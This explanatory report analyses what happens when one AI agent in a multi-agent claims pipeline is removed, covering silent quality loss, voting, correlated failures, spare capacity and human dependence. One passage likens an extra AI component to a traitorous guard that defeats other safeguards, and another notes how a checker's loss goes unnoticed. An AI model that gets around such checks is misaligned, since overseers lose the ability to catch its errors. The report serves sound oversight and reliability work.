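# Taking one AI component out of service: backups, single points of failure and operator dependence

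## What it means to take one AI component out of service

Many organisations now pass work through several AI components in turn. For example, one reads incoming messages, another looks up information, and a third writes a reply for people to approve. A component is any AI part of the system that can be replaced separately. It can be a model, which is the trained program that produces the answers; a hosted service run by an outside company; or an agent, which is a language model that carries out a role in several steps, often using tools such as a database search. Any component can break down. Someone can also switch it off, or its supplier can withdraw it, while the rest of the system keeps running.

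Engineers dealt with the general problem long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defined a common vocabulary for failures and backups that applies to systems ranging from single logic gates to whole networks with their human operators. Most of it carries over to AI components. However, a language model that has lost something it needs may keep producing fluent, ordinary-looking text, and this difference causes a good deal of trouble.

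### A claims office with five agents

Insurance claims are a convenient example because insurers already build systems like this. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle small claims for food that spoils in a power cut. Seven agents plan the work, monitor data security, verify the cover, confirm the weather, check for fraud, calculate the payout and write an audit summary. A person then decides whether to pay. Allianz is also developing claims agents for motor and health insurance with Anthropic, an outside model supplier.

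Take a simpler, imaginary office that receives 400 home insurance claims a day. Five agents and two human supervisors deal with them:

- The intake agent reads the claimant's form, emails and photographs and opens a file.
- The retrieval agent searches the policy and the claims history and attaches the clauses that apply.
- The drafting agent proposes a decision and an amount, and writes the letter.
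- The checking agent compares the letter with the clauses and figures in the file. It sends back any letter that does not match, say 20 a day.
- The coordinating agent hands out each step, tracks where every claim stands and passes finished files to the supervisors.

The supervisors approve payments and take the odd cases themselves. Without any agents, the two of them could settle perhaps 30 claims a day.

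The agents can be removed one at a time, with each put back before the next is removed. Without the coordinator, the other four agents still function, but they receive no work and none can take over its role. The supervisors' queues run empty within minutes, and someone asks why. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes this hub-and-spoke arrangement and notes that the specialised agents generally cannot see the full task. A careless restart could also pay a claimant twice if only the coordinator held the record of which payments had gone out.

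Without the intake agent, new claims stop reaching the later agents, but those agents finish the files they already have, so the supervisors may not notice a gap for an hour or two. Without the drafting agent, the letters stop, but the supervisors still receive files with the right clauses attached and can write the urgent letters by hand.

The effect of removing the retrieval agent depends on whether the drafting agent can start without the policy clauses. If it can't, work stops and an error appears. If it can, it may write a letter based on what home insurance policies usually contain. The letter will read well, but it may cite a limit or an exclusion that this claimant's policy does not have.

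When the checker is out of service, letters go out slightly faster than before because none of them goes back for correction. Every screen looks normal. The 20 faulty letters a day now reach the supervisors, who each have 200 files to approve in an eight-hour day, or just under two and a half minutes per file. Some errors will get past them, and the office may first learn of these from a complaint weeks later.

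That outcome assumes that the coordinator treats a missing check as no objection. If an engineer had instead built it to hold every letter until the checker approves, losing the checker would stop the office as visibly as losing the coordinator. How noticeable a loss is depends as much on how the other components respond to it as on the lost component's job.

### Visible stoppage and silent loss of quality

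Work visibly stops or slows when the coordinator is out of service, but without the checker, output keeps arriving in its usual form and people may not notice that more of it is wrong.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a halt, in which activity ceases, from a content failure, in which the information delivered is wrong. They separately ask whether a detecting mechanism signals the failure to the user. Either kind of failure may or may not be signalled. For example, a nightly report can stop without anyone noticing, and a wrong figure can arrive with a warning. Detecting mechanisms can also fail, either by missing a real failure or by raising a false alarm. If a checking agent keeps rejecting good letters, supervisors may tire of the false alarms and start to ignore it.

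Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean that no output arrives, but recent work on agents uses it to mean nearly the opposite. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a silent failure is an action that takes effect on the wrong target without any signal, so the error carries into later steps. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), which studies agents that operate design software, counts a silent failure when the agent produces a valid-looking object and declares the job complete, but the object fails at least one check of whether it is what the user asked for. The term "silent loss of quality" avoids confusion between these meanings.

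*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes how a checking agent, or verifier, exposes failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Ordinary monitoring catches timeouts and malformed replies, but not well-formed answers that are out of date or unsupported. When the verifier rejects such an answer, the system can use the rejection as a signal to fetch fresh evidence, try again or pass the case to a person. Taking the verifier out of service removes that signal.

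Language models can also fail in a way that Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls "fail-plausible". In one incident, a logging bug saved a web error page where a personal-assistant system expected news items. A model downstream wrote a confident analysis of a supposed crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest without raising an alarm. Wu built and runs the system, and an AI model drafted the paper under Wu's supervision, so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is. In the claims office, the equivalent would be a retrieval agent that returns an error message and a drafting agent that writes a polite letter based on it.

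### Four ways to lose a component

A component may stop answering, usually without warning. The failure is obvious because requests time out or return errors.

A component may also keep running but give wrong answers. The office then gets no warning and may not find out for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, but the company opened an investigation only late in the month. It found three separate infrastructure bugs. One had been sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers since 5 August, and a routine change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The company's own tests had missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. A customer whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be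 sent there again, so a claims office could have had a much worse month than the averages suggest. Fortune (2026) reported another round of complaints in April 2026, about the coding tool Claude Code, with users angry at how the company had responded before it published an explanation.

The operator may switch the component off. Avižienis and colleagues call this a shutdown, an intentional halt by someone authorized to order it. For planned maintenance, the office can choose a quiet Sunday. If the supervisors discover at eleven in the morning that the drafting agent has been misquoting a clause, they can delay the shutdown to prepare for it only as long as they are willing to let bad letters go out.

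Finally, the supplier or a public authority may withdraw the component. Routine retirement gives the most warning. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model and names a recommended replacement. After retirement, requests to the old model fail with an error. For Claude Opus 4.1, the notice came on 5 June 2026 and the retirement on 5 August. However, some cloud platforms that resell the models set their own retirement dates, and Anthropic advises customers on any cloud platform to look up the date that applies to them instead of waiting for an email.

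A government order can take an AI model out of service without notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that a directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. It barred foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not reliably verify every user's nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's retirement schedule lists June 2027 as the earliest date that model could be retired, but such dates cover only the supplier's own plans.

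What counts as a component also matters in a withdrawal. The claims office has five agents. If all five run on the same model, losing that model removes the whole office at once, including the agent that was supposed to check the others. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together for one shared reason. It can happen even when no model is withdrawn. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, and their agreement then looks like confirmation.

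### Backups, and the people around them

A single point of failure is a part whose loss alone stops or spoils the whole system's work. In the claims office, the coordinator is the obvious one, but the checker is one too if nobody else catches the same errors.

The usual remedy is redundancy, which means having more than one part able to do the same job. Redundancy is sometimes planned and sometimes accidental. For example, a supervisor who spent ten years writing claims letters could take over from a drafting agent, even though no diagram of the system lists the supervisor as a backup.

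One form of redundancy is to run several agents on the same task. The office could give each claim to three drafting agents and compare the amounts they propose. Each agent is a replica, and the program that picks the answer is the voter. If two replicas propose £1,200 and one proposes £12,000, a majority voter takes £1,200, but it takes the wrong figure if two replicas misread the policy in the same way. The more often replicas err together, the less protection they give. The voter is also a new single point of failure.

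Alternatively, the office could use one drafting agent and keep a second model in reserve. Switching to the second when the first fails is called failover. Failover needs a trigger, and one based on timeouts won't activate when the agent promptly returns the wrong clause.

The spare part also needs headroom, which is enough unused capacity to take on the lost part's work. Two intake agents that each handle 200 claims a day cannot back each other up if 200 is the most either can manage. If there is not enough headroom, the office can aim for graceful degradation, a reduced but safe service. It might settle only claims for burst pipes and storm damage under £500, tell everyone else to expect a delay, and have the supervisors handle the hardship cases by hand.

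That last plan assumes that the supervisors can do the work. Operator dependence means that people cannot do, check or restore a task without a given component. A supervisor may have some of these abilities but not others. One may be able to write a claims letter but not know how to restart the coordinator, while another may be able to restart it but not tell whether a letter applies the right exclusion. People can become dependent by losing skills, and Reid and colleagues add that the path for training new experts may close once agents take over the junior jobs. Dependence can also arise without any loss of skill, if the only list of open claims is in the coordinator's memory or the engineer who wrote its instructions has left.

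Dependence on a component can also make people reluctant to shut it down. Suppose the supervisors suspect the drafting agent and have full authority to stop it. If they stop it, 400 claims a day will fall to two people who can settle 30. The supervisors may well leave the agent running and hope that nothing is wrong.

### Two questions, and what could answer them

Taking one AI component out of service tests whether the work continues correctly and whether people can still run, check and stop the system. An office can do well on one test and badly on the other. A spare coordinator that takes over in seconds keeps the claims moving, but the supervisors may never learn that the switch happened. An office with no spare may have staff who know the paper procedure and can say exactly which claims are waiting.

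Most of the available evidence concerns the first question. Reliability theory shows how much a backup helps under stated assumptions, chiefly that the parts fail independently. Tests that give many models the same problems can show whether that assumption is reasonable for AI. Experiments that disable or corrupt one agent in a team can isolate cause and effect because the experimenters know the right answers, but the tasks tend to be tidier than a claims file. Switching tests show whether a substitute model does the same job from the same instructions.

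Outage records come from real services and can show how often components stop and for how long. They are a poor guide to silent loss of quality, because an incident enters the record only after somebody notices it. Wu acknowledges that his own collection also lacks failures that nobody has noticed yet.

The most direct evidence on the second question comes from studies in which people work with an AI tool and then without it, although a session of an hour or two is weak evidence of how a supervisor who has approved letters for three years would cope. Cases of forced withdrawal can provide evidence on both questions from real organisations with real stakes, but there are few of them, and much of the public information comes from suppliers and governments with a position to defend.

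Exercises can test whether the preparations that rules require actually work. Wu's system had 67 automatic checks that ran for months without testing anything, and Wu now breaks parts of the system on purpose to see whether each alarm fires. A claims office could do the same by switching off the checker for an hour, adding a few faulty letters to the queue and seeing whether the supervisors catch them.

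## What theory says a backup can and cannot do

A chain of components is less reliable than any one of its parts. Suppose that every claim in the imaginary claims office passes through all five agents, and that each agent handles 99% of claims correctly. The chance that all five get a given claim right is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. Of the 400 claims that arrive each day, about 20 go wrong, although each agent mishandles only about four. This calculation assumes that no agent repairs an earlier mistake and that the agents fail independently, meaning that a mistake by one does not change the chance of a mistake by another.

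Backing up one agent makes the chain only slightly more reliable. Suppose the office adds another retrieval agent, also 99% reliable, which takes over whenever the original fails. Retrieval then fails only when both agents do, on 0.01 × 0.01 of claims, or one in 10,000. The other four agents still have no backup, so the chain improves only from 95.1% to about 96.05%, and some 16 claims a day still go wrong. Even a retrieval agent that never failed would leave the chain at 96.06%. Backing up all five agents would raise it to about 99.95%, or one bad claim every five days.

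An office that can afford only one backup should back up its least reliable agent. If the drafting agent is right only 90% of the time and the other four agents are right 99% of the time, the chain succeeds on about 86.5% of claims. Adding a second drafting agent of the same quality raises that to 95.1%, while adding a spare retrieval agent raises it only to 87.3%.

All these figures assume the spare takes over whenever the office needs it. A timeout trigger misses retrieval failures that return the wrong clause. If half of the retrieval failures are of this kind, the original chain of five reaches about 95.6% instead of 96.05%.

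### Voting among three, and then two

Voting avoids the detection problem, because nobody has to know in advance which replica is wrong. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's (1952) lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He wanted to know how a network of parts that sometimes misfire could still compute reliably. He proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them give.

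Let p be the chance that one replica gives a wrong answer, and suppose again that the replicas fail independently. All three are wrong with probability p³. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three can be the one that is right. Adding these together gives the chance that the vote fails:

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.10 this is 0.030 − 0.002 = 0.028. If a drafting agent proposes the wrong amount on 40 of the 400 claims, a vote of three such agents would produce about 11 wrong amounts.

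How much the vote helps depends on how often each replica is wrong. If each is wrong 1% of the time, the vote fails on about 0.03% of claims. If each is wrong half the time, voting doesn't help. If each is wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to about 65%.

The formula is a little pessimistic in one respect, because it counts every case of two wrong replicas as a failed vote, even when they are wrong in different ways. If one replica correctly proposes £1,200 and the other two propose £900 and £12,000, there is no majority, and a well-built voter would pass the claim to a person.

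With one replica out of service, the voter has two answers left and needs a new rule. If it accepts an answer only when both replicas agree, it returns a correct answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, which is worse than a single replica's 90%. In another 18% of cases exactly one replica is wrong, so the two disagree and the office can see that something needs attention. Both are wrong in the remaining 1%.

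| Arrangement, for 400 claims a day | Correct | Sent to a person | Wrong and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 360 | 0 | 40 |
| Two replicas that must agree | 324 | 72 | 4 |
| Three replicas, majority vote | 389 | 0 | 11 |

The table treats two wrong answers as if they always matched, as the formula does.

Whether the office should prefer two replicas to one depends on the cost of an unnoticed error (E) and the cost of having a supervisor settle a disagreement (R). With one replica, the average cost per claim is 0.10E. With two that must agree, it is 0.01E + 0.18R. The pair is cheaper when an unnoticed error costs more than twice as much as a review (0.09E > 0.18R). This calculation leaves out the cost of running the extra replica and assumes that the supervisor always decides correctly.

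A supervisor who picks the wrong amount in 10% of the disagreements raises the error rate by 0.018, to 0.028. This equals the failure rate of the three-way vote because the supervisor now takes the missing replica's place.

Time may be a bigger obstacle. If each of the 72 disagreements takes ten minutes to settle, they use up 12 of the two supervisors' combined 16 hours, leaving less than 45 seconds for each of the other 328 files. An office in this position might reasonably require agreement on large payments and let a single replica decide the small ones, where an overpayment costs less than the review. The rule is also a poor fit for any system that has to keep acting, such as an aircraft's flight controls, which can't wait for a person to break a tie.

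Disagreements between replicas are visible only if the voter reports them. In a test in *More Agents, More Reliable* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the only failed vote came after a service error had left only two replicas. The voter dropped an item that just one of them had listed.

### Shared causes and the voter's own mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, because the drafting agents may share an instruction, a document store and much of their training data. They certainly share whatever the retrieval agent gives them. If it attaches last year's policy to the file, three drafting agents will read it and may agree on the wrong amount. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that replicating the final agent can't hide an error that every replica receives from upstream.

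Engineers use the beta-factor method as a simple way to account for replicas failing together. Tunctürk and colleagues adapt it from an international guideline on safety-related electronics. The method divides each replica's failures into those with a shared cause, which disable all the replicas at once, and those that occur independently. The beta factor is the fraction with a shared cause.

Suppose that a fifth of each replica's 0.10 has a shared cause:

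1. The shared part is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. On 2% of claims all three replicas fail together, and no vote can help.
2. On the other 98% of claims, each replica must fail often enough to bring its total back to 0.10. That rate is (0.10 − 0.02) ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0816.
3. Putting 0.0816 into the voting formula gives about 0.0189.
4. The vote therefore fails on 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0189 of claims, or about 0.0385.

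With fully independent failures, the figure was 0.028. If half of each replica's failures had a shared cause, it would be about 0.058, and if all of them did, three replicas would be no better than one. When the replicas differ in quality, Tunctürk and colleagues calculate the rate of shared failures from the best replica's failure rate, since a failure that hits all of them can't happen more often than the best one fails.

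The voter can fail too. A program that compares three numbers will hardly ever go wrong, but a voter that first has to find the number in a letter, and decide whether "£1,200" and "£1,300 less the £100 excess" are the same answer, has more ways to make a mistake. Every claim passes through it, so it is another link in the chain. If v is the voter's failure rate, the whole arrangement fails with probability

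v + (1 − v) × (failure rate of the vote)

With v = 0.01 and the 0.0385 from the beta-factor example, the result is about 0.048. The office had 40 wrong amounts a day with one drafting agent. It hoped a vote of three would reduce that to 11, but it still gets 19.

Adding replicas lowers this failure rate only so far. Five replicas, with the same shared causes and the same voter, would fail on about 3.4% of claims. An unlimited number would still fail on about 3.0%, which consists of the 2% on which every replica fails and nearly all of the voter's 1%. The voter sets a floor on the failure rate, because even perfect replicas would leave its 1%. If a fifth of the replicas' failures are shared, three replicas with a voter that fails on more than about 6.4% of claims do worse than one replica with no voter.

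Von Neumann noted that a network can't be more reliable than the last part that produces its output. He also worked out the effect of repeatedly tripling everything and taking a vote. If each voting part fails less than one time in six, the error rate settles slightly above the part's own. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time lead to a final error rate of about 10%. At one in six or worse, each repetition pushes the result closer to a coin toss. He called a rigorous version for whole networks impractical. It needed parts that failed less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly tripled the number of parts for every extra step in the longest chain.

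Von Neumann avoided the limit set by the last part's error rate by designing a network with no single last part. Each message travels along a large bundle of lines, and the network treats it as "yes" if nearly all the lines are active and "no" if nearly all are silent, so a few misfiring parts make no difference. A claims office can't do this all the way through, because it eventually has to send one letter and pay one amount.

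Von Neumann assumed for simplicity that malfunctions were independent, but said in the same lectures that it would be much more realistic to let them depend on one another and on the state of the network.

### When the same inputs are hard for everyone

The beta factor represents all shared failures with a single number, which the analyst has to supply. Tunctürk and colleagues have no direct estimate, so they try a range of values. A single number also can't describe failures that cluster on particular inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built a model for that case in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

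They considered programs that different people write independently to the same specification. For each input, they define an intensity, written θ: the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on that input. An easy input has a θ near zero. On any one input, two programs picked at random both fail with probability θ². Averaging over all the inputs gives

chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

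If two programs failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same input would be the square of the average failure probability. In theory, the probability is higher than this by the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Programs written by people who work separately and never communicate will therefore still tend to fail together.

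This can do more damage than the beta-factor example suggests. Suppose that 90% of claims are routine and a drafting agent gets 5% of those wrong, while the other 10% are hard and it gets 55% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is still 10%. Now bring in more agents from the same population:

- Two agents are both wrong on 3.25% of claims, where independence predicts 1%.
- A vote of three fails on 6.4% of claims, where independence predicts 2.8%.
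- A vote of five does slightly better, at 6.0%, but a vote of seven is back up to 6.1%.
- With more and more agents, the failure rate climbs towards 10%, which is where a single agent started.

The last result arises because a large majority is almost always right about routine claims and almost always wrong about hard ones, so it fails on nearly all of the hard 10%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in their examples, where the best number of versions can be modest, and a vote can do worse than a single program if a large enough share of programs fail on the hard inputs.

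The rule for two surviving replicas also looks less attractive in the example with hard claims. When the replicas fail independently, one in 19 failures is a joint error that nobody would see. In this example the share is roughly one in five, and 13 wrong amounts a day go unnoticed instead of four.

In another of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and almost 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen. Five versions still cut failures about a hundredfold, so redundancy is well worth having in this example, but assuming independence would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of more than a thousand. Eckhardt and Lee made up the distribution of difficulty because there was little evidence at the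 time to estimate a real one.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that a program with a fault fails whenever the same conditions recur, and that the uncertainty is in which inputs will arrive. Running three copies of the same deterministic program therefore doesn't protect against its faults. Language models can vary from run to run, so asking the same model three times may catch an occasional slip, but it won't catch a clause that the model misreads every time.

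Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in 1989 by dropping the assumption that all the versions come from one population. If the office uses two different methods, each has its own pattern of difficulty, θ₁ and θ₂, and

chance that both fail = (average θ₁ × average θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Covariance measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* reports that the pair is then more reliable than independence would predict. The same paper treats the Eckhardt–Lee result as the worst case, even when the covariance is not negative.

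Suppose two drafting methods are each wrong on 10% of claims. For one, the hard claims are the tenth that depend on photographs. For the other, they are a different tenth that depend on unusual policy wording. Each method gets 55% of its hard claims wrong and 5% of the rest. Both are wrong on the same claim in 0.75% of cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent and 3.25% if the same claims were hard for both.

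In practice, it is hard to tell whether two methods really differ. A language model and an ordinary program that looks up limits and does the sums are a good candidate for a pair that does, since the program won't add up wrongly and the model can read a rambling email. The same model given two differently worded instructions is a much weaker candidate. Two models from competing companies fall somewhere in between, and only measuring their errors can show where.

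Both models are also limited as a guide to purchasing because they describe what to expect on average from a randomly chosen pair of versions, as Popov and Strigini (1998) observe in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*. The office has one particular pair, which may be much better or much worse than average. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that diverse versions can clearly be expected to bring some improvement over a single one, but that there was no agreement about how much.

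### Spare capacity

A backup that works properly can still fail if it has too much to do. Suppose three services share the office's drafting work. Each can handle 100 units and runs at 60% of capacity, so together they carry 180 units. If one goes down, the other two carry 90 units each and the work continues.

Three services with a capacity of 100 units each carry 210 units in total when they run at 70%. If one is removed, the other two would each have to run at 105%, which is impossible. In general, n equal services can absorb the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity. The limit is 50% for two services, about 67% for three and 80% for five.

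Service can be poor even when load stays just under the limit. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with requests arriving at random at a single server, the average time to get an answer is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − load), so raising the load from 60% to 90% makes the average time four times as long. If the coordinator gives up on any draft that takes more than three times as long as usual, it may report a failure even though both surviving services are working normally.

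Above the limit, a backlog builds up. If the two remaining services can each draft 100 letters an hour and 210 requests arrive every hour, ten are left over after the first hour and twenty after the second. Requests begin to time out, and the load grows further if the coordinator resends them. If one of the two overloaded services then crashes, the last one receives 210% of what it can handle, and the loss of one service has spread to all three.

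*Redundancy Killers* (1998) distinguishes three ways two parts can both fail: for unrelated reasons, because something outside damaged both, or because the failure of one caused the failure of the other. An overload that spreads from one service to the next is the third kind, not a common-cause failure, so the beta-factor calculation doesn't cover it. The three drafting services could come from different suppliers, run different models and never misread the same clause, and they would still go down one after another if each had too little spare capacity.

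The office can stop the spread by turning work away. To bring the two remaining services down to 90%, it has to accept 180 requests an hour instead of 210, refusing or delaying one in seven. Someone should decide beforehand which claims to refuse or delay, because otherwise that will depend on which requests happen to time out.

Voting and load sharing also compete for the same capacity. Three services that share the work equally each handle a third of the claims, so having all three vote on every claim would triple their load. If each runs at 60% of capacity while sharing, it would need to run at 180% to vote on everything, so an office can't count the same three services as both its voting replicas and its spare capacity.

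People usually have the least spare capacity of any backup. If the plan is for the two supervisors to take over when every agent stops, it gives them more than thirteen times the work they can handle.

### Do organisations spoil their own backups?

The calculations so far have treated people as parts with fixed abilities. Scholars of organisations have argued for decades about whether this makes sense for redundancy, because people know when a backup exists and may change what they do.

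Martin Landau, a political scientist, made the classic case for backups in *Public Administration Review* in 1969. He applied to government von Neumann's argument that adding spare parts is usually much cheaper than making every part perfect, and he disputed the belief that two offices doing similar work are always a waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) connects this belief with the American defence budgeting system of the 1960s, which set out to find overlapping weapons projects, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighter aircraft, and replace them with a single best one.

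That step is open to question. A vote among transistors works if they misfire independently, but two government offices may hire from the same schools and read the same reports. If they do, Eckhardt and Lee's variance applies to them as much as to programs. Landau's opening story is better evidence than the analogy. He was on an airliner that landed safely with a faulty rudder, and the pilot later told him that he had compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Those features were different parts whose functions overlapped with the rudder's, which is closer to Littlewood and Miller's case than to three identical machines. In the claims office, the nearest equivalent is the supervisor who can still write a letter. A manager who cuts that skill because it duplicates the drafting agent is removing the kind of overlap that Landau's pilot relied on.

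In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, made a similar argument in work that became known as high-reliability theory. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, and partly credited this record to people with overlapping duties who watched one another's work.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. His normal accident theory is that some systems have so many hidden interactions, and so little slack between steps, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. A safety device adds interactions of its own, so it may make the system less safe.

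Perrow started from accidents and the Berkeley group from organisations that had avoided them, so neither approach shows whether the same organisation would have done better or worse with fewer backups. Either school could also cite the history of nuclear weapons in its favour. Milan, in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, quotes a 1993 book by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who judged that the American military had kept its weapons safe less successfully than people knew, but more successfully than they should have expected.

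Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, made the pessimistic view more specific. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could reduce security in three ways. An extra guard might be working with the attackers. Guards might become less careful because they relied on their colleagues, which he called social shirking. Managers who felt safer might take bigger risks, which he called overcompensation. These three problems and Perrow's point about complexity all have counterparts in a system of AI components.

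The effect of added complexity can partly be calculated. The extra part is the voter, and the replicas stop being worth using once its unreliability exceeds the 6.4% break-even point given earlier. A simple voter should stay well below that. Perrow's argument applies more strongly to interactions that nobody has anticipated. The failed vote in the Hull test is a small example, since the researchers' model had left out the rule for two surviving replicas.

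The traitor among the guards corresponds to a component that gets around or defeats the other safeguards. A bigger team is more likely to include a traitor, but Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that it also copes better with one. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, while one among twenty probably isn't. A bigger team can also require two people for every critical task. Extra AI components offer the same protection only if they can overrule or outvote the bad one. An extra agent that has unchecked access to the payment system adds risk and no protection.

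Greater risk-taking can wipe out a real gain in reliability. A vote of three independent drafting agents cuts errors from 10% to 2.8%. If managers respond by letting the agents decide claims four times as large, the average loss per claim goes up, because 0.028 × 4 is 0.112, compared with 0.10 before. Managers who know the true error rate may reasonably decide that faster settlement is worth the money. But if they rely on the 2.8% when hard claims have pushed the true rate to 6.4%, they might triple the size of the claims, expecting losses to fall slightly, and see them almost double.

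Sagan's argument about shirking depends on how much people slacken. In his illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, two guards are 84% effective together, compared with about 94% if neither slackened. Three do slightly worse than two, and six are completely ineffective. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every guard added. Under the same rule, the force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines gradually.

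Bunn thinks his version is more plausible because many sites around the world use large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that six guards are useless. This is fairly weak evidence, since experienced people can share a mistake. His stronger argument is that there was no public data on the true curve and theory alone can't determine it. He proposed measuring it in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to undergo, but admitted that guards who know they are being tested may not slacken as they would on an ordinary night.

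Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation, which supported two of them. Common-mode error could make the system backfire. Shirking mostly made the system inefficient, but also made the common-mode problem worse. Because the simulation took its mechanisms from Sagan, it tests whether his reasoning is consistent and provides little evidence of how strongly real guards or supervisors behave that way.

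Two safeguards that both slacken a little still catch more errors than one. If two people each catch 75% of errors when working alone, and both slacken by the same amount, each must drop below 50% before the pair does worse than either did alone. But removing one safeguard can leave an office worse off than before it was added. Suppose that the checking agent catches 75% of faulty letters and that the supervisor also caught 75% before the office had a checker. If the supervisor keeps reading just as carefully, the two together catch about 94%. If the supervisor relaxes and catches only 20% of the faulty letters that the checker misses, they still catch 80% between them, slightly more than the supervisor used to catch alone. If someone then switches the checker off, the office catches only 20% of its faulty letters, down from 75% before it had a checker, until the supervisor notices and gets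 back into the habit of reading carefully.

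## Experiments on whether different models fail independently

A backup's value depends on how often it fails on the same inputs as the part it replaces, which only testing can measure. Before language models, the main evidence on these shared failures came from programs that people wrote.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. Engineers were using a two-version form by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed.

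In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the common assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program.

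Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. However, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The students gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which difficulty varies from input to input.

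Voting still helped a great deal. The average version failed on about 700 inputs per million, and the average group of three on about 40. If failures had been independent, the group of three would have failed on at most 1.5 per million.

Algirdas Avižienis, an early proponent of N-version programming and co-author of the 2004 taxonomy of failures, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had not followed the method properly because they worked casually and did little testing. They also cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, which found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 detected before the programs were accepted.

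In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles study had counted faults and never tested independence. Different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can still make both fail on the same input. The programs written by Knight and Leveson's students also had lower failure rates than any the critics had published. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected independence.

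The reply is convincing on independence. Stricter methods might still have reduced joint failures, as the critics argued, but neither side had measured that.

Another objection, which matters more for AI systems, is that the experiment counted a vote as failed whenever two of the three versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is reasonable for missile defence, but a claims office can send a disagreement to a supervisor. The office therefore needs to know how often both models in a pair are wrong and how often they are wrong in the same way.

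### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200-test screening. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

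Voting reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131, or by about two-thirds, whereas voting among the students' programs removed about 94% of failures. If the coding agents' programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure per million. Since a vote of three can fail only where at least two programs fail, the 429 inputs must often have caused a large share of the 48 programs to fail.

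Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Changing the tool or programming language doesn't fix an ambiguous instruction. Still, 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three had no failures, and agents can produce extra versions far more cheaply than programmers can. The result may not carry over fully to new problems, because this specification is decades old and the models' training data may include discussions of it.

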